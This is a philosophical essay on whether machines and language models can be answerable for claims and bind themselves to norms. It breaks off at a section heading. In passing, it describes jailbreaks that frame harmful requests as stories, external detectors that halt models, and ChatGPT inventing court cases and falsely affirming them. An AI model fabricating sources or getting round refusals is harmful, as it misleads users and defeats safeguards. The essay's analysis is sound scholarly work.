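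Still, a community normally has grounds for conferring the status. In Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, a two-year-old says "The house is on fire". We don't take him to have claimed that it is, because he doesn't know what he would be committing himself to or what would count as evidence for it. If a five-year-old says the same thing, we ask how she knows and what she thinks we should do, and so hold her responsible for a claim. Sparrow and Flenady, retelling the story, add that the two-year-old isn't about to grab his toy and run. Understanding that the house is on fire requires seeing this as a reason to get out.

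A pocket calculator is a weaker candidate for responsibility than the two-year-old. It treats nothing as evidence for or against its total, and it does nothing differently because of that total. Brandom makes a similar comparison with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, and we can draw conclusions from what it says, as we do from a thermometer reading. But the parrot doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green", so the word means nothing to it.

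People can also hold back from a commitment. In an example that Brandom takes from Sellars, John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lights. Ties that he would call green under the lights often turn out to be blue outside, so he learns to say "It looks green" instead of "It is green". Because he is no longer claiming that the tie is green, nobody can prove him wrong by taking it outdoors. A calculator with a weak battery might show a warning next to its total, but it would be holding back as John does only if it could have committed itself to the total. Whether a chatbot holds back when it begins an answer with "It seems that" also depends on whether it could have committed itself to the answer.

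### Avowing a belief

Pettit explains what a person gives up by making a commitment. Suppose Mary says that an old bridge is safe but refuses to walk across it. She could offer two excuses. One is that she misread her own mind and never believed the bridge was safe. The other is that she changed her mind, perhaps because she noticed a crack.

If Mary had only reported her belief, the way she might report a friend's, she could later say that she had misread her mind, as one can misread a friend's, or that she had changed it. But people don't usually speak about their own beliefs like this. Mary looks at the bridge, makes up her mind and says that it is safe. Pettit calls this avowing a belief. By avowing it, she gives up the first excuse but keeps the second. If she pledges to cross the bridge tomorrow, she gives up the second excuse as well.

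She can do this without being infallible about herself, as long as she makes sure she acts on what she says or accepts the blame if she doesn't. That makes her words more useful to other people, who know she has something to lose if she lets them down.

A calculator can't give up an excuse, because it has none to offer. If the manual says that the manufacturer accepts no liability for errors, the manufacturer has kept an excuse for itself. A language model that writes "I believe the total is 105721" is a harder case. The sentence could be a report on the model's inner state, which researchers might check by measuring how much probability the model gives to other totals. If the sentence is an avowal, it would have to affect what the model does next. If the model then used 105621 in a tax return, it would have to correct the return or explain what had changed.

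### Having something at stake

Mary may care about her reputation, but a person can also care whether the bridge is safe. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Haugeland had in mind a condition for thinking about anything at all, though the remark sounds like a complaint about feelings. Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss his reasons in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview published in 2006.

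Haugeland starts from the idea that a thought can be about a thing only if the thing can show the thought to be wrong. In science, a theory rules out certain results, and scientists deliberately run experiments that might produce them anyway. Someone who didn't care when results conflicted with a theory couldn't be a scientist, because research consists largely of trying to resolve such conflicts. Haugeland calls this concern ordinary responsibility. He thinks at least some people must also be capable of a deeper kind, a readiness to give up the whole theory if the conflict can't be resolved.

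The history of astronomy has examples of both. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravitation. A program that could only search for new planets could not have found that explanation.

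Caring about the truth is different from wanting to avoid a penalty. A clerk who cares only about keeping his job will correct the mistakes his manager might notice and may leave the others. So a machine that merely avoids whatever its users punish does not care about the truth itself.

Haugeland was confident that computational machines couldn't take responsibility, because people can refuse to follow a rule they are given, while a computer has to execute whatever program has the highest priority. He dismissed as absurd, "and even vile", the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule of her own, but he didn't show that it was false. Neurons don't choose whether to obey the laws of chemistry, so a brain can't refuse at the level where a computer can't. If we say that a person refuses even though her neurons had no choice, we can't deny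 that a machine refuses merely because its processor had none. This objection doesn't undermine Haugeland's demand that a thinker care about the truth, but without the argument about refusal, that demand gives no general reason to exclude machines.

### The testimony gap

Brandom's account matters to anyone who relies on a machine's answers. Sparrow and Flenady argue that asserting something is an act for which one is responsible. They hold that machines can't be responsible for anything, and their own reason is that machines lack expressive faces and bodies. It follows that a machine can't assert anything or give testimony. Unless a person vouches for its output, that output gives us no reason to believe anything. They call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm and no person had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

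Suppose a hospital program classifies a shadow on a scan as a tumour, and a radiologist tells the patient so. If there is no tumour, she can't justify what she said by citing the program's result. Sparrow and Flenady use the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justification and excuse to argue that this would at most excuse her. To justify herself, she needs a reason for having trusted the program. She doesn't have to understand how it works, because it may be enough that she has compared its results with biopsies for years and that her colleagues respect her judgement. Members of her profession decide whether someone in her position may vouch for the program, and they can later reverse that decision, as judges can overturn a precedent. For this reason Sparrow and Flenady think we can cover the testimony gap but never close it.

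Sparrow and Flenady overstate the case when they write that a machine's output is worthless as evidence without someone to vouch for it. Suppose you are exploring an abandoned house and a smoke alarm goes off. You don't know who made it or whether anyone has ever tested it, but you have good reason to leave. Sparrow and Flenady themselves accept Brandom's point that we can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. So a machine's output can be evidence even if it isn't anyone's word, although in the abandoned house you would have no one to complain to if the alarm was false.

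Sparrow and Flenady also wrote that ChatGPT could produce the sentence "if something is red then it cannot be green" but couldn't stop at a red light. But driverless cars stop at red lights, and language models can now operate other software. A developer could connect one to a building's sensors so that it announces a fire, unlocks the doors and calls the fire brigade. Unlike Brandom's two-year-old, that machine would act on its words. Sparrow and Flenady would still deny that it had asserted anything, because nobody could hold it responsible if it failed. Their argument therefore depends much more on responsibility than on a lack of practical ability.

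Other philosophers think machines already make assertions. Almotahari quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why, if an airport employee's announcement over the loudspeaker is an assertion, the same announcement by a computer isn't. Passengers learn the gate number in the same way from both. One answer is that the airport vouches for the announcement in both cases, and passengers who miss their flight because the wrong gate was announced will complain to the airport, whether an employee or a computer made the announcement.

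Almotahari gives a different answer. In a cooperative conversation, a speaker who tells a hearer something takes the hearer's aims into account and tries to get things right for the hearer, which is a kind of respect. Someone who benefits from this respect without returning it is mooching, so we ought to return it. We owe no such respect to present language models. Therefore they don't have any for us and can't assert things the way people do. The weak point is the claim about what we owe them. Anyone who suspects that a chatbot is really trying to get things right for him will also suspect that he owes it something in return, so the argument is unlikely to change his mind.

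#### Leighton on sensitivity and responsibility

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton accepts that language models take part in conversation but denies that they are answerable for what they contribute. A system is sensitive to norms if it follows them and adjusts when someone points out a violation. It is responsible to norms only if it recognises that they bind it and treats what it says as its own commitment. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a user corrects it, and it apologises and agrees that the capital is Canberra. In a new conversation, the model may give Sydney again. Leighton concludes that the model adjusted its output without revising any commitment. Its sentences can serve as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use it.

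Leighton argues that reasoning traces and stored memories don't change this, because a model can look up an old answer without standing by it. To become responsible, the model would have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as limiting what it may say now, and deal with any conflict by defending, revising or withdrawing something.

The example of Sydney is weaker than it seems. A man with severe amnesia may accept a correction and see why he was wrong, then forget and make the same mistake ten minutes later, but he did correct himself. Leighton could reply that if we showed the man both answers in his own handwriting, he would see that he had to give one up. It would be fair to give a model the same opportunity. We could show it both answers, tell it that both are its own, and see whether it tries to resolve the conflict and keeps to the result.

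Leighton says both that the argument applies only to current kinds of model and that better training could never make a model an agent, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. But a conceptual difference doesn't settle which things are tools and which are agents. The difference between being solvent and being bankrupt is also conceptual, and companies still go from one to the other.

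#### Schlangen on taking part in norms

An earlier paper, *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022), puts more weight on disagreement. If you say "There is a tiger" and I think it is only Tibby, my oversized tabby cat, I can object that you have misapplied the word, or I can question your authority to say how people should use it. You can defend yourself against both objections. Schlangen calls this norm participation and contrasts it with norm conformance, which is all an image-captioning program achieves when it has learned to label pictures as people do.

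Exchanges like this are common. Schlangen cites a comparison of several languages in which speakers tried to fix a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and a study in which about half of what children aged 12 to 18 months tried to say led to some repair. Occasionally the matter goes to court, as in 1893, when the United States Supreme Court ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes, although botanists class it as a fruit.

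Schlangen argues that accuracy can't replace taking part in such disputes, because accuracy requires a fixed set of right answers, and many words don't have one. Gardeners, for instance, disagree about which plants are weeds, and no collection of labelled photographs could settle the disagreement. This argument works well for "weed" and "vegetable" but poorly for addition, where the right answers are fixed. A calculator that never made a mistake would have nothing to dispute with its users, so Schlangen would need some other reason to deny that norms bind it.

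He also reasons that a machine can't "suffer the consequences" of its claims. He concludes that the organisations that deploy such systems have to answer for the systems' output. Chatbots can now argue at length about whether a tomato is a vegetable, so his argument depends more on this reason than it did in 2022.

### Making a machine accountable by treating it as such

If answerability is a social status, perhaps we could give it to machines. Brandom says that a community decides, rather than discovers, how competent someone must be before it holds her responsible. The law already extends the status to companies. A company can sign a contract, break it and lose the resulting lawsuit, although it feels nothing.

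Pettit argues that companies really are fit to be held responsible, and that this is more than a legal fiction. Part of his argument concerns a difficulty that groups have with consistency. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to recall a heater. They agree that the company should recall it if it has a fault and the fault is dangerous, and otherwise should not. They vote on each question:

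| | Does the heater have a fault? | Is a fault of this kind dangerous? | Should we recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority view is not. If the company announced all three results, a customer could fairly accuse the company, but none of its directors, of contradicting itself. For others to rely on its word, the company needs a way to detect and remove such conflicts. It might, for example, let the first two votes settle the third. It would then recall the heater even though two of its three directors voted against a recall.

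Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own, in the sense that its judgements are not just those of most of its members. He holds it responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can form a judgement about the options, and has enough control to act on that judgement. These conditions do not include having a body or feelings. *Corporate Moral Credit* likewise argues that a company can be directly concerned for other people through the way it makes decisions, without emotion or consciousness.

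The example of the company helps the case for machines only up to a point. People run the company's procedures, and when a customer complains, a person reads the letter and understands it. If everyone left, the company would still have files and a bank account, but nobody would be there to see that the three votes conflict. Companies therefore show that something can be answerable without a body or a single stream of consciousness, but not that it can be answerable if nothing in it understands the demand for reasons.

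Legal treatment isn't enough by itself either. Admiralty courts have long allowed people to sue a ship, and if the owner doesn't pay, the court can sell the ship. But the court doesn't expect the ship to give reasons for what it did. If a parliament allowed people to sue pocket calculators, calculators too would have a legal status without being able to give reasons.

Brandom would agree, because he thinks the calculator would have to acknowledge the commitment itself, as well as be recognised by others. *Recollection and Recognition*, which sets out his account of these attitudes, distinguishes acknowledging a responsibility from attributing one to oneself. Suppose a man reads a list of unpaid parking fines and thinks that the owner of a certain car owes the city £60, but doesn't recognise the number plate as his own. He has attributed the debt to someone who is in fact himself, but he hasn't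 acknowledged that *he* owes it. Similarly, a program could keep a list of all the claims made under its serial number without acknowledging that it is responsible for them.

Baker, in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that computers can't form intentions because doing so requires a first-person perspective, which they lack. If she is right, no computer can undertake a commitment, however we treat it. *Machine Intentions* points out that her conclusion holds for all possible machines only if her reasons for denying computers this perspective apply to all of them.

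Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, describes a more gradual route to moral responsibility, which he thinks requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. The chess computer Deep Blue showed little of either. A machine that had to manage many tasks at once would come closer, because it would need to watch for its own oversights and wasteful habits. The premise that a *calculator* undertakes nothing holds on all of these views. Even Fleig-Goldstein, who counts the ability to change strategy as commitment, would not find that ability in an ordinary pocket calculator. Anyone who applies the premise to other machines has to establish it case by case.

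### Sanctions that could matter to a machine

Someone who is answerable usually has something to lose. An accountant who makes a mistake could lose her client or her licence, and she may feel ashamed. If we smash a faulty calculator, only its owner is worse off. It isn't obvious how we could sanction a more advanced machine and not just repair it. Marking down a model's wrong answers in training, for instance, is more like adjusting it than punishing it.

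We could try to give a machine something to lose. An engineer might build a trading program designed to increase the balance of its own account, and a court could then fine it. The fines would probably change what the program did, but so would a tax. Unlike a tax, a fine also expresses the judgement that whoever is fined has done wrong, but the program might treat the two as the same cost.

Another way to sanction someone is to stop taking their word. Suppose a program plans deliveries for a hundred drivers, and can do its job only if they follow its directions. After it sends several of them to the wrong address, the drivers begin to ignore it. Given its purpose, the program now has a reason to check its addresses and tell the drivers what went wrong. This is roughly the pressure that Pettit thinks would lead people to avow their beliefs. The sanction can work even if the program has no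 feelings, but only if the program can connect the drivers' distrust with its own mistakes.

Sparrow and Flenady would reply that the program doesn't suffer, and they link punishment with suffering. That link is plausible for murder but much less so for arithmetic. A mathematician who learns of a gap in her proof may be mortified or calm. If she calmly withdraws the proof because of the gap, she has answered the criticism as well as anyone could. The criticism has to give her a reason, but it doesn't have to hurt. So the demand for a sanction that a machine could *suffer* looks like a condition on blame, and norms of reasoning may not require blame.

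Another objection to holding machines accountable is practical. If people could blame the delivery program, the company that sold it might escape blame. Critics of corporate responsibility similarly worry that a company's guilt can shield its managers. This is a good reason for a legislature to be careful, but it doesn't affect whether the program owes anyone an explanation, because a claim can be true even if saying it has bad consequences.

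### Reasoning without anyone to answer to

Giving testimony involves at least two people, but a person can reason alone. Suppose a castaway has 120 biscuits, decides to eat three a day and concludes that they will last fifty days. They will last only forty, so he has made a mistake in reasoning, even though no one will ever ask him to explain it.

A defender of the argument can say that the castaway is still answerable, because if someone landed on the island, they could justifiably ask how he got fifty. The defender can add that he learned to divide from people who corrected him. This reply works for the castaway, but it weakens the premise, because being answerable would then depend on what would happen if others were there, and not on anything they actually do.

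The two-year-old from Brandom's example is more troublesome. Suppose he watches his mother hide a biscuit under one of two cups, but a screen keeps him from seeing which. He lifts the red cup, finds nothing, and goes straight to the blue one. We would naturally say that he worked out where the biscuit was. Yet we don't hold him responsible for his conclusion any more than for his announcement about the fire. Brandom can say that the child only responds reliably to an empty cup and isn't yet reasoning. That is consistent with the rest of his view, but only someone who already accepted much of that view would find it the better description.

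Brandom worries that without other people, there would be no difference between being right and seeming right to oneself. But the castaway can discover his mistake alone, when he runs out of biscuits on the forty-first morning. Haugeland's scientists likewise risk having their theories refuted by experiments, not only rejected by colleagues. An explanation of how the castaway's numerals got their meaning may have to mention other people, but once the numerals have that meaning, running out of biscuits can show him that he was wrong.

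Being "bound" by a norm can mean two things. A judgement may be correct or incorrect by the norm, or whoever makes the judgement may owe others an account of how they met the norm. The argument is convincing about owing an account, which is what matters when a patient asks a hospital why it trusted a program. But it doesn't show that a judgement can be correct or incorrect only if whoever makes it owes others an account, and the examples of the castaway and the two-year-old suggest that this is false.

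Suppose a space probe has permanently lost contact with Earth. It calculates that its fuel will last fifty days, detects after thirty that less remains than it predicted, and traces the discrepancy to a mistake in its own division. If the castaway was reasoning, isolation doesn't prevent the probe from reasoning too. One might still object that the castaway holds himself to his figures, whereas engineers decided that the probe should check its own.

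## Whether a built or trained system can bind itself

If people installed all of a machine's norms, as engineers did with the space probe, it is natural to doubt that any of those norms can be the machine's own. A related doubt is older than electronic computers.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

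Turing replied to her in 1950. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he pointed out that her remark does not rule out building a machine that learns. He added that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. In his view, people who think a machine can't surprise its programmer assume that anyone who knows a set of facts sees all their consequences at once.

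Turing's plan for a learning machine is more relevant to norms than a machine's ability to surprise us, since a die can surprise us too. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Turing argued that a machine governed entirely by fixed rules could still change some of its rules, because learning changes only lesser, temporary ones. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can pass and repeal laws.

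Lovelace was writing about originality, but something can be bound by a norm without being original. A pupil who carries the 1 when adding follows a rule that other people worked out centuries ago, and it can still be her rule.

### Norms from parents and norms from programmers

Children don't choose their first norms. Suppose parents teach their daughter to keep her promises. At five, she keeps them to avoid a scolding. At eight, she tells her father that he promised to take her swimming and didn't. At fifteen, she decides that a promise made under threat doesn't count. The rule came from her parents, but they can no longer control what she takes it to require, even of them. So to tell whose norm it is, we have to ask what the learner can do with it as well as where it came from.

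In *Re-Expressing Normative Pragmatism in the Medium of Computation*, the AI researcher Richard Evans describes how he and his colleagues gave social norms to the characters in *The Sims*, a computer game about everyday life. In earlier versions, a Sim might invite a guest in and then go off to have a bath. The new version included practices such as visiting, with expectations for host and guest and steps for dealing with violations. For instance, a host could warn a rude guest and then tell him to leave. But the Sims can do very little with these norms. A Sim who faces several expectations at once acts on the one that best satisfies its current desires.

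Evans calls the Sims heteronomous, meaning that something other than themselves rules them. A Sim can't examine one of its desires, find it distasteful and replace it. It also can't learn a new practice during the game. The girl would be in the same position if she could keep a promise only when she felt like it.

### A program that constructs its own rules

Evans later built a program that writes rules for itself. *The Apperception Engine* (Evans 2022) bases it on Kant, who held that rational beings act on their conception of laws. Evans stresses that, for Kant, they make these laws themselves. "Apperception" is Kant's term for the self-awareness that comes with having experiences as one's own.

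Kant asked what a mind must do to turn a stream of sensations into experience of a single world. On Evans's reading, it has to construct objects, properties and general rules that explain the stream. It may construct any it likes, as long as they meet certain conditions of unity. In simplified form, the main ones are:

- Every object lies within a single whole.
- Every change falls under a rule that the mind has constructed.
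- Every concept belongs to a set of alternatives, as when everything is either on or off.
- Whenever the mind applies a concept to an object, it also gives the object a particular property that fits, which it may have to imagine.

In Evans's worked example, the program receives 50 noisy readings, one at a time, from two light sensors called a and b. Each reading is a shade of grey, coded as three binary digits. Nothing in the input shows which readings belong to the same moment. For each of the 49 pairs of neighbouring readings, the program has to settle whether the later one came at the same moment or at the next. That makes 2⁴⁹ possible groupings, or about 560 trillion. It also has to sort the shades into classes, which we can call p and q and which roughly mean that a sensor is on or off. It treats the first eight readings like this:

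| Reading | Sensor | Shade | Class assigned | Moment assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 100 | p | 1 |
| 2 | b | 101 | p | 1 |
| 3 | a | 001 | q | 2 |
| 4 | b | 101 | p | 2 |
| 5 | b | 000 | q | 3 |
| 6 | a | 100 | p | 3 |
| 7 | a | 101 | p | 4 |
| 8 | b | 100 | p | 4 |

At the first moment both sensors are p. At the second, sensor a changes to q, although neither sensor was q before. To explain this, the program invents a third sensor, c, from which it has no readings, and arranges all three in a ring. It then constructs two rules. A sensor that is q at one moment is p at the next, and its right-hand neighbour becomes q. The q therefore travels around the ring:

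| Moment | Sensor a | Sensor b | Invented sensor c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | p | q |
| 2 | q | p | p |
| 3 | p | q | p |
| 4 | p | p | q |

The rules predict that a will be q again at the fifth moment. The program also supplies a shade for c at every moment, to meet the last of the conditions above. Putting every shade in class p would have met all the conditions more simply, since nothing would then change and the program would need no rules of change. But Evans programmed it to favor theories that distinguish more shades, as well as shorter theories. An earlier technical paper, *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), reports that the engine could also work out earlier readings and fill in missing ones, and that it did both much better than the neural networks used for comparison.

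Lovelace's description fits this program badly, because nobody ordered it to invent a third sensor or to pass a q around a ring. But Evans wrote the conditions of unity, and the program can't revise them. He could answer, following Kant, that without such conditions there would be no single subject to make any rules. That is reasonable, because people don't choose the conditions of having a mind either. But this answer doesn't cover the preference for short theories, on which Evans says Kant gave no guidance.

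### Making a rule and holding oneself to it

Suppose a woman resolves never to work on Sundays. One Sunday she wants to work, so she changes the rule to allow it, and she does the same whenever she is tempted again. She has made all her rules and never broken any, but she hasn't bound herself to anything. Kant saw this difficulty. If I impose an obligation on myself, it seems I can also release myself from it.

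The Apperception Engine is in much the same position as this woman. It receives the whole sequence at once and constructs rules that fit it. Evans says that if the readings arrived continuously, the program would have to build a new theory from scratch each time. If the 51st reading contradicted the old rules, the program would construct rules to fit all 51 readings, without questioning the new reading or concluding that the old rules had been wrong.

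The program's rules do affect some of its readings, however. The shade 011 could belong to either class, so the program can use its rules to decide which. Evans compares this with reading the words "THE CAT" when the H and the A have the same ambiguous shape. But the program never has to choose between a clear reading and a rule it made earlier.

The opposite fault is never to change one's rules, and in Evans's account Kant thought that anyone who never changed them would be a mere machine. Binding oneself therefore requires keeping a rule long enough for it to conflict with something, and giving it up only for a reason. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, makes a similar point about beliefs. Someone who sees a food truck's window close as the sky darkens, and judges that the truck is closed, should withdraw that judgement if the window opens again. Like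 Leighton, Rousse distinguishes giving up a commitment because it has proved mistaken from merely changing state in response to new input. In a review, Compston (2024) attributes to Evans the claim that an AI built on Kant's principles could be in some essential respects a person like us. The Apperception Engine offers little support for this claim, because it has no earlier commitments to give up.

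Another of Evans's programs, Sim Philosophers, comes closer in this respect. Based on Brandom's account of giving and asking for reasons, it simulates a debate in which each philosopher keeps a record of what everyone has claimed and who is entitled to which claim. A simulated philosopher has to justify or withdraw any claim it isn't entitled to, including one it made earlier in the debate. These philosophers have no say in the rules of debate, but an engineer could combine the two programs so that a system constructed rules, kept a record of them and had to defend them against later evidence. Brandom himself doubts that anyone could program a genuine language user in this way.

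### Brandom's test for artificial intelligence

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom proposed a test quite different from Turing's. The test is whether we can break down the ability to use a language into simpler abilities that don't require language, and then recombine them by an algorithm. Long division can be broken down in this way, since anyone who can multiply, subtract and follow the steps in order can do it without already knowing how to divide.

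Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, explains why Brandom thinks language fails the test. A language user must treat some utterances as claims, and some inferences from them as good and others as bad. But whether an inference is good depends on what else is true. If someone strikes a dry, well-made match, we infer that it will light. The inference is bad if the match is in a strong electromagnetic field, good again if the match is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, and bad again if there is no oxygen in the cage. Since almost any fact could matter, it can seem that whoever learns something new must recheck all her beliefs. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

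Language makes the problem worse, because it lets us invent new properties without limit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he turns on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, but that gives nobody a reason to check whether the floor will still hold. Language users must therefore be able to ignore most of what they could consider. Brandom argues that only language users have this ability, because ignoring something requires being able to attend to it, and we need language to attend to properties like being a fridgeon. If so, any list of the abilities that make up language use will be circular, because it will include one that already requires language.

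Schaefer replies that animals can ignore things this way too. A lioness stalking a zebra doesn't consider whether to spin around three times, or whether the pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra. She could attend to such things, since a circus could train her to spin for food. Brandom might answer that she can't define new properties as we can. But most people have never thought about fridgeons, and they ignore them just as easily as the lioness ignores the pebble. Schaefer's reply makes it plausible that ignoring doesn't require language, though an engineer couldn't learn from it how to program a machine to ignore things.

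Nobody has to program a language model step by step to ignore what is irrelevant. Brandom allowed that training can produce abilities we don't know how to build by algorithm. A model asked whether a floor will hold a piano will normally discuss the joists and not the fridge, although no programmer gave it a list of what to leave out. The trained model still runs on simple arithmetic, which doesn't require language. If the model uses language in Brandom's sense, then language use can be broken down into steps that don't require language after all. To deny that the model uses language in this sense, Brandom would have to say what else it lacks, such as responsibility for its claims.

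### Sarma's argument against trained systems

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the way language models are trained is exactly what prevents them from being governed by norms. A rule can forbid a particular output. A norm, such as not asserting anything without sufficient evidence, also applies in situations that nobody has foreseen. Sarma holds that a system governed by norms must meet two conditions:

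- It must treat some boundaries as untradeable, so that no gain elsewhere makes it acceptable to cross them. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
- It must be able to halt when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if going on has the highest expected value. Sarma calls this apophatic responsiveness.

In Sarma's example, a plane's instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot keeps optimising on meaningless data, while a human pilot stops because continuing would be wrong, not because stopping scores higher. Whatever alerts the pilot can't be a conclusion of the pilot's own reasoning, since faulty reasoning can't be trusted to detect its own faults, and a second check would itself need checking. Sarma compares this alarm with the pain that makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove, and with a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its program hangs.

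Training on people's ratings seems to rule out both conditions. It combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else raters care about into a single score, and adjusts the model to increase that score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, 101 points of user satisfaction outweigh it. A system that always gives the highest-scoring output also never halts, because it can only move on to the next best one. Sarma concludes that no improvement in training could solve the problem. One of Sarma's examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had said yes.

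Sarma says that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, which can't be right. An electric kettle may have a cut-out that breaks the circuit when the element overheats. The cut-out halts the heating directly, and it does so however much we want hot water, so the kettle meets both conditions. Sarma could say that the kettle's boundary isn't a *normative* one, but the conditions were supposed to explain what makes a system responsive to norms. The argument for a special alarm is also weak. Some people are born unable to feel pain, watchdog timers can fail, and no system can check all of its own checks, whether or not they involve reasoning.

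The conditions might still be necessary. In that case, we need to know whether training really prevents a model from meeting them.

#### Whether a trained model maximises anything when it runs

According to Sarma, maximising an objective determines everything such a system does. This describes training better than use. When a trained model writes an answer, neither the model nor the software that picks each piece of text usually calculates how much reward each possible answer would have earned in training. If the software always picks the most probable piece, it maximises only the probability of each piece.

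Sarma makes a similar distinction to explain why people aren't optimisers in this sense. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but the mechanisms it left them with don't calculate reproductive success at every step. The same could be true of a trained model. Training might instead produce a model that does pursue a high score, and we would have to examine the model to find out.

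Training a system on a single score can also give it a limit that it doesn't trade off against other goals. Suppose an engineer generates thousands of lift controllers at random and scores each one, adding a point for every passenger delivered and subtracting 1,000 for every accident. One controller weighs the length of the queue against the danger of moving with the doors open. Another cuts the motor whenever the doors are open, and it gets the highest score. The engineer traded passengers off against accidents when she chose the scores, but the winning controller keeps the lift still while the doors are open, however many people are waiting.

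The scale itself can contain a boundary. Suppose raters give an answer 0 to 10 points for satisfaction and subtract 11 for each unsupported claim. No gain in satisfaction can then offset an unsupported claim. Sarma rejects infinite penalties as unstable, but a finite penalty is enough when the possible gain is limited.

Such a scale still lets a system accept a small risk of an unsupported claim in exchange for a higher satisfaction score. An answer with a 5% chance of containing one unsupported claim loses 0.55 points on average, and one extra point for satisfaction outweighs that. But people take similar risks whenever they state something from memory.

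#### Whether a refusal counts as halting

When a language model refuses a request, it typically writes something like "I can't help with that." Sarma regards this as one more high-scoring output. Sarma's evidence is that users can get around refusals with "jailbreaks", for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a story. According to Sarma, the new wording makes complying score higher than refusing.

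Another explanation is that the model doesn't recognise the disguised request as harmful. A customs officer who is fooled by a false label hasn't traded his duty for anything. We could test this by leaving the request undisguised and increasing what the model would gain by complying, such as a higher score on its task. A model that trades should comply once the gain is large enough, whereas the size of the gain shouldn't matter to one that only fails to recognise disguised requests.

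The way models choose words provides a better argument for Sarma's view. A standard model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability above zero, so it never completely rules out complying. Models compute these probabilities from scores, and if the first token of a compliant answer scores 20 below the first token of a refusal, it is *e*⁻²⁰ times as likely, or about two billionths. But a slip that rare would be an accident rather than a trade-off. Software also often sets the probability of very unlikely tokens to exactly zero before picking one.

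Developers can also add a detector that stops the model mid-sentence. Sarma calls this external management, not self-government. But Sarma also says that the front part of the human brain can override reward signals from deeper regions, and we count both as parts of the same person. If a detector monitored the model's internal states, and the model changed its plan when the detector stopped it, it would be hard to say why the detector was not part of the system. Sarma is right that a filter with a fixed list can't recognise violations nobody foresaw. A trained detector may recognise some of them, but we would have to test it to find out how many.

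#### Whether people meet the conditions

People constantly trade thoroughness against time, although Sarma counts thoroughness of inquiry among the boundaries that can't be traded away. An accountant might add up a £4 lunch bill once and check a £4 million total three times. She would be foolish to give both the same attention. So at least some norms of reasoning require us to make trade-offs.

Consistency looks more like a boundary that can't be traded away. Nobody would believe that it is both raining and not raining in return for £1,000, but that may be only because people can't choose their beliefs, not because an alarm stops them.

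People also often fail to halt, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. Sarma answers that people can halt and sometimes don't, whereas a trained system can't. But Sarma concedes that no outside observation can conclusively establish that anyone has the required alarm. Our evidence that other people have it is that they sometimes stop even when stopping is to their disadvantage, and can tell us why. If a machine did the same, that would be at least some evidence that it has the alarm too. Sarma could discount this evidence because of how the machine was trained, but only if training has made it a maximiser, which is in dispute.

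### What being made rules out

None of these arguments shows that having a maker, inheriting norms or learning from scores prevents a system from binding itself. Some designs do prevent it, because a system can't hold itself to a rule if it retains nothing of the rule when the rule applies, or if it can't detect that what it is doing conflicts with the rule. But these are features of particular designs, and an engineer can change them.

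The makers' power to rewrite a machine looks like a more serious obstacle. A company could retrain a model overnight and remove a rule the model had set for itself. But a brain injury could make a woman forget her promise, and that wouldn't show that she had never bound herself. If the company rewrites the rule whenever the rule becomes inconvenient, however, the model is just following the company's current rule and, like the woman with her Sundays, doesn't bind itself.

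Training also makes it hard to find out whether a model has bound itself. The text it learned from is full of resolutions and promises, so it may write "I will check every total twice" whether or not this affects what it does later. A tester could let it adopt this rule at the beginning of a long job. Later, she could offer a higher score for speed, or tell it that an accountant has already checked the totals. What it did in the two cases would show something about its relation to the rule:

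| | Offered a higher score for speed | Told that an accountant has checked the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Holds itself to the rule for a reason | Keeps checking | Stops checking |
| Gives way to any pressure | Stops checking | Stops checking |
| Repeats a fixed routine | Keeps checking | Keeps checking |

Developers could train a model to produce the pattern in the top row, so the tester would need temptations and reasons unlike any in the model's training. Parents teach their children the same pattern, and they also find out whether the children have internalized it when the children face a temptation nobody warned them about.

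## What present systems do when they reason and explain themselves

A tester who tempts a model sees only what the model writes. Researchers have also looked inside models and compared the steps that led to an answer with the model's own account of them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and one of their examples is an addition problem.

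### How a language model adds 36 and 59

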